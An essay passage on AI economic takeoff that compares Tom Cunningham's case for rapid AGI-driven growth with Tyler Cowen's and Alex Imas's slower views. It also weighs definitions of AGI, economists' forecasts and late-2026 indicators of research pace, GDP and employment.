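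The speed of diffusion is a separate uncertainty. Very capable systems might spread quickly by adapting themselves to each workplace and solving their own deployment problems, but Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes two Princeton researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect transformative effects to take decades. The evidence in Sarma and colleagues' review comes from much weaker AI. In a 2025 trial, for example, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. This result is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own productivity, but it is weak evidence of how fast a system that could do the whole job would spread.

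### Cunningham's case for rapid transformation

The economist Tom Cunningham, formerly of OpenAI, argues in his April 2026 draft essay *Taking AGI Literally* that AGI would change the economy almost immediately. He defines AGI as AI that can do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. He treats such AI as extra labour in a standard growth model, starting with 100 million human-equivalent AGIs, all in the United States, and doubling their number every year.

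The American workforce is about 165 million, so total labour would grow by 38 per cent in the first year and by more than 80 per cent from the fourth. Cunningham rounds this to a doubling every year. If labour receives two-thirds of income, he writes, output then rises by a third a year even before investors add more capital. That figure is too low. In the model he uses, output is proportional to labour to the power of two-thirds, and

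$$2^{2/3} \approx 1.59,$$

so output would grow by 59 per cent a year. More capital and faster research would raise this further, until land, energy or minerals ran short.

Cunningham also answers the objection that diffusion takes decades. Suppose that potential output doubles every year, while actual output closes only 3.4 per cent of the gap each year, a half-life of 20 years. Actual output then grows by 3, 10, 21, 36 and 55 per cent in the first five years, because the gap becomes so large that closing even a small part of it produces rapid growth.

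The calculation works only if potential output keeps doubling while actual output lags, but the actual economy has to build the chips, robots and power stations. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, investment in AI computing infrastructure was 1.4 per cent of United States output in early 2026, up from 0.7 per cent. Six more doublings would take it to 90 per cent of today's output. The AGI workforce could keep doubling for a few years on a rising share of investment, but after that it would need much cheaper computing or an economy that was already growing fast.

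### Cowen and Imas

Cunningham names Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, among those who seem to disagree. Cowen's fullest statement on the same question, *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), came a year earlier. In it, he guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth, and stresses that he isn't being pessimistic about the models. He was still giving about the same figure in a keynote posted in June 2026, according to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026).

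Cowen's main argument is that human bottlenecks will limit how much AI speeds up growth. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, for example, the number of new drugs will depend on how fast regulators approve them. He adds that inefficient sectors, such as government and universities, tend to become a larger share of the economy as efficient ones get cheaper, and that these inefficient sectors will adopt AI slowly. He also notes that American growth has rarely stayed far from 2 per cent for long, even as earlier technologies were adopted.

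Cunningham responds to the objection about bottlenecks by saying that if a human is still necessary, AGI has not arrived. That works for technical bottlenecks but not for legal ones. An AI might be able to do everything a drug regulator does and still have no authority to approve a drug, and a clinical trial takes time whoever runs it. Cunningham replies that regulation would have to keep getting tighter to hold growth down, while the rewards for evading it grew. He has the stronger argument about the historical record, because two per cent growth through the spread of electricity and computers is weak evidence about a technology that could do all of people's work, which no earlier technology could.

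Cowen (2026) returned to the subject in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind in July. He says people will have to rebuild all their institutions around strong AI. He thinks this will take less than the 40 years that electricity took, but far more than a year or two. His growth figure seems small beside that description, because an extra half a percentage point a year makes an economy only 22 per cent larger after 40 years than it would otherwise have been.

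Cunningham also names Imas, who is harder to count as an opponent. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas considers whether output could fall because displaced workers had no money to spend. The essay uses a story Cunningham suggested, about an island where machines take over all the fishing and coconut picking. The 100 workers then earn nothing, and the ten owners already have all the fish and coconuts they want, so most of the machines stand idle. In a numerical version, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 5 per cent and output falls by 48 per cent.

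That result requires owners who don't want anything new and savings that nobody can profitably invest. Imas thinks these conditions are too extreme and that AI probably won't shrink the economy, though weak demand could push growth towards the lower end of current forecasts. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, he said individual economists' forecasts aren't very useful and he would rather work out what would have to be true for each scenario.

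Imas also expects people to keep paying for human involvement in some services. In one of his experiments, people valued a unique art print much more if a person had made it than if AI had. Cunningham accepts that such preferences could keep people employed. But they mainly affect how much of total income goes to workers, and the output of everything else could still double every year.

### Separating the words from the facts

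Some of this disagreement is about what "AGI" means. According to *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a post from the American think tank FAI, some scholars hold that existing systems already qualify under looser definitions. Anyone using such a definition can truthfully say that AGI has arrived without transforming the economy, and Cunningham need not disagree. Cowen doubts that AGI is well defined and regards AI's strength as a continuum. Imas's essay supposes that AI automates most labour, which is close to Cunningham's premise. But one of its reasons for doubting that output would shrink is that the transition will be gradual, with people keeping an advantage in work that requires physical presence, trust or human judgement. Cunningham would call that stage pre-AGI.

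Low growth forecasts can mislead in the same way. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual productivity growth. Cunningham (2025) objects that Acemoglu effectively assumes AI will get no better. According to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*, Acemoglu has since signed a statement that AI could bring a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. This is compatible with his estimate, which is about existing AI, because the statement is about what much stronger AI might do.

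Fixing the wording doesn't remove all of the disagreement, though. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gave economists, AI company staff and other groups the same written scenarios. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably. Economists forecast growth of only 3.5 per cent a year in that scenario, which would double output in about 20 years. The experts' disagreement came more from their beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy than from their beliefs about how fast AI would improve. This is evidence against Cunningham's earlier view that the pace of AI progress was the main source of disagreement.

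The wording still differs slightly, since "most" tasks are not "every" task. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the divide largely to economists' belief in "weak links", the tasks that hold back production when everything else speeds up. If AI did most tasks, a few weak links might keep growth at 3.5 per cent, even if Cunningham is right about AI that does them all. But the economists were forecasting as far as 2050. For their figure to hold, either AI must fail to learn the remaining tasks for decades after 2030, or laws, materials and slow institutions must restrain growth even after it has learned them. Cunningham and the economists disagree on these factual questions.

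"Fast" is also ambiguous. If growth jumped overnight from 3 to 59 per cent a year, as in Cunningham's model without extra capital, output 16 months later would be double what it had been four years before that, but it wouldn't double within any single year. This would be a slow takeoff by the four-year clause of Christiano's test, even if growth later reached 100 per cent. It would be fast by the eight-year clause, because a two-year doubling would begin before an eight-year doubling had finished.

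### The reading in late 2026

The pace of AI research is the measure by which a takeoff is most plausibly under way. METR's best estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In a joint statement reproduced by Clark, signatories including senior scientists at several leading AI companies say that those companies think they could be close to automating AI research.

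Capabilities are also rising quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours in December 2025. By November 2026, METR was reporting up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks. This increase isn't a substantial discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. It also doesn't show whether AI can readily do 20 per cent of cognitive work, so takeoff by Davidson's definition may or may not have begun. Under definitions that time takeoff from AGI, it has begun only if one accepts a loose definition of AGI.

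Economic output shows no takeoff. The United States economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). At that rate output doubles in about 16 years, whereas Christiano's slow takeoff requires it to double in four. Growth has averaged 3.1 per cent since 1947 (Econbrowser, 2026, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3*), and the forecast cited in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) is 2.9 per cent for the next quarter.

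Part of the growth comes from AI, but more from building it than from using it. Investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). According to Econbrowser, much of the AI spending went on imports, so its net contribution was smaller. Building data centres raises output whether or not the AI inside later makes anyone more productive. The Takeoff Tracker's June readings also gave no decisive evidence of a takeoff.

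Employment and market structure seem to have changed little. In June, Imas told Patel that the share of prime-age Americans with jobs was the highest ever except for a peak around 2000. In October, Imas and colleagues saw no big effects on either, though demand for experienced managers was steady or rising. They attribute this to AI's poor coordination. Cowen would attribute it to slow institutions.

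At the start of the hidden-laboratory scenario, outsiders would see faster research but ordinary output and employment. They would see the same if bottlenecks were about to slow the research down, or if companies were a few years away from putting the new systems to use. Outsiders couldn't tell these cases apart from output and employment figures until much later. They could do so sooner with evidence from inside the laboratories, if the companies shared it.
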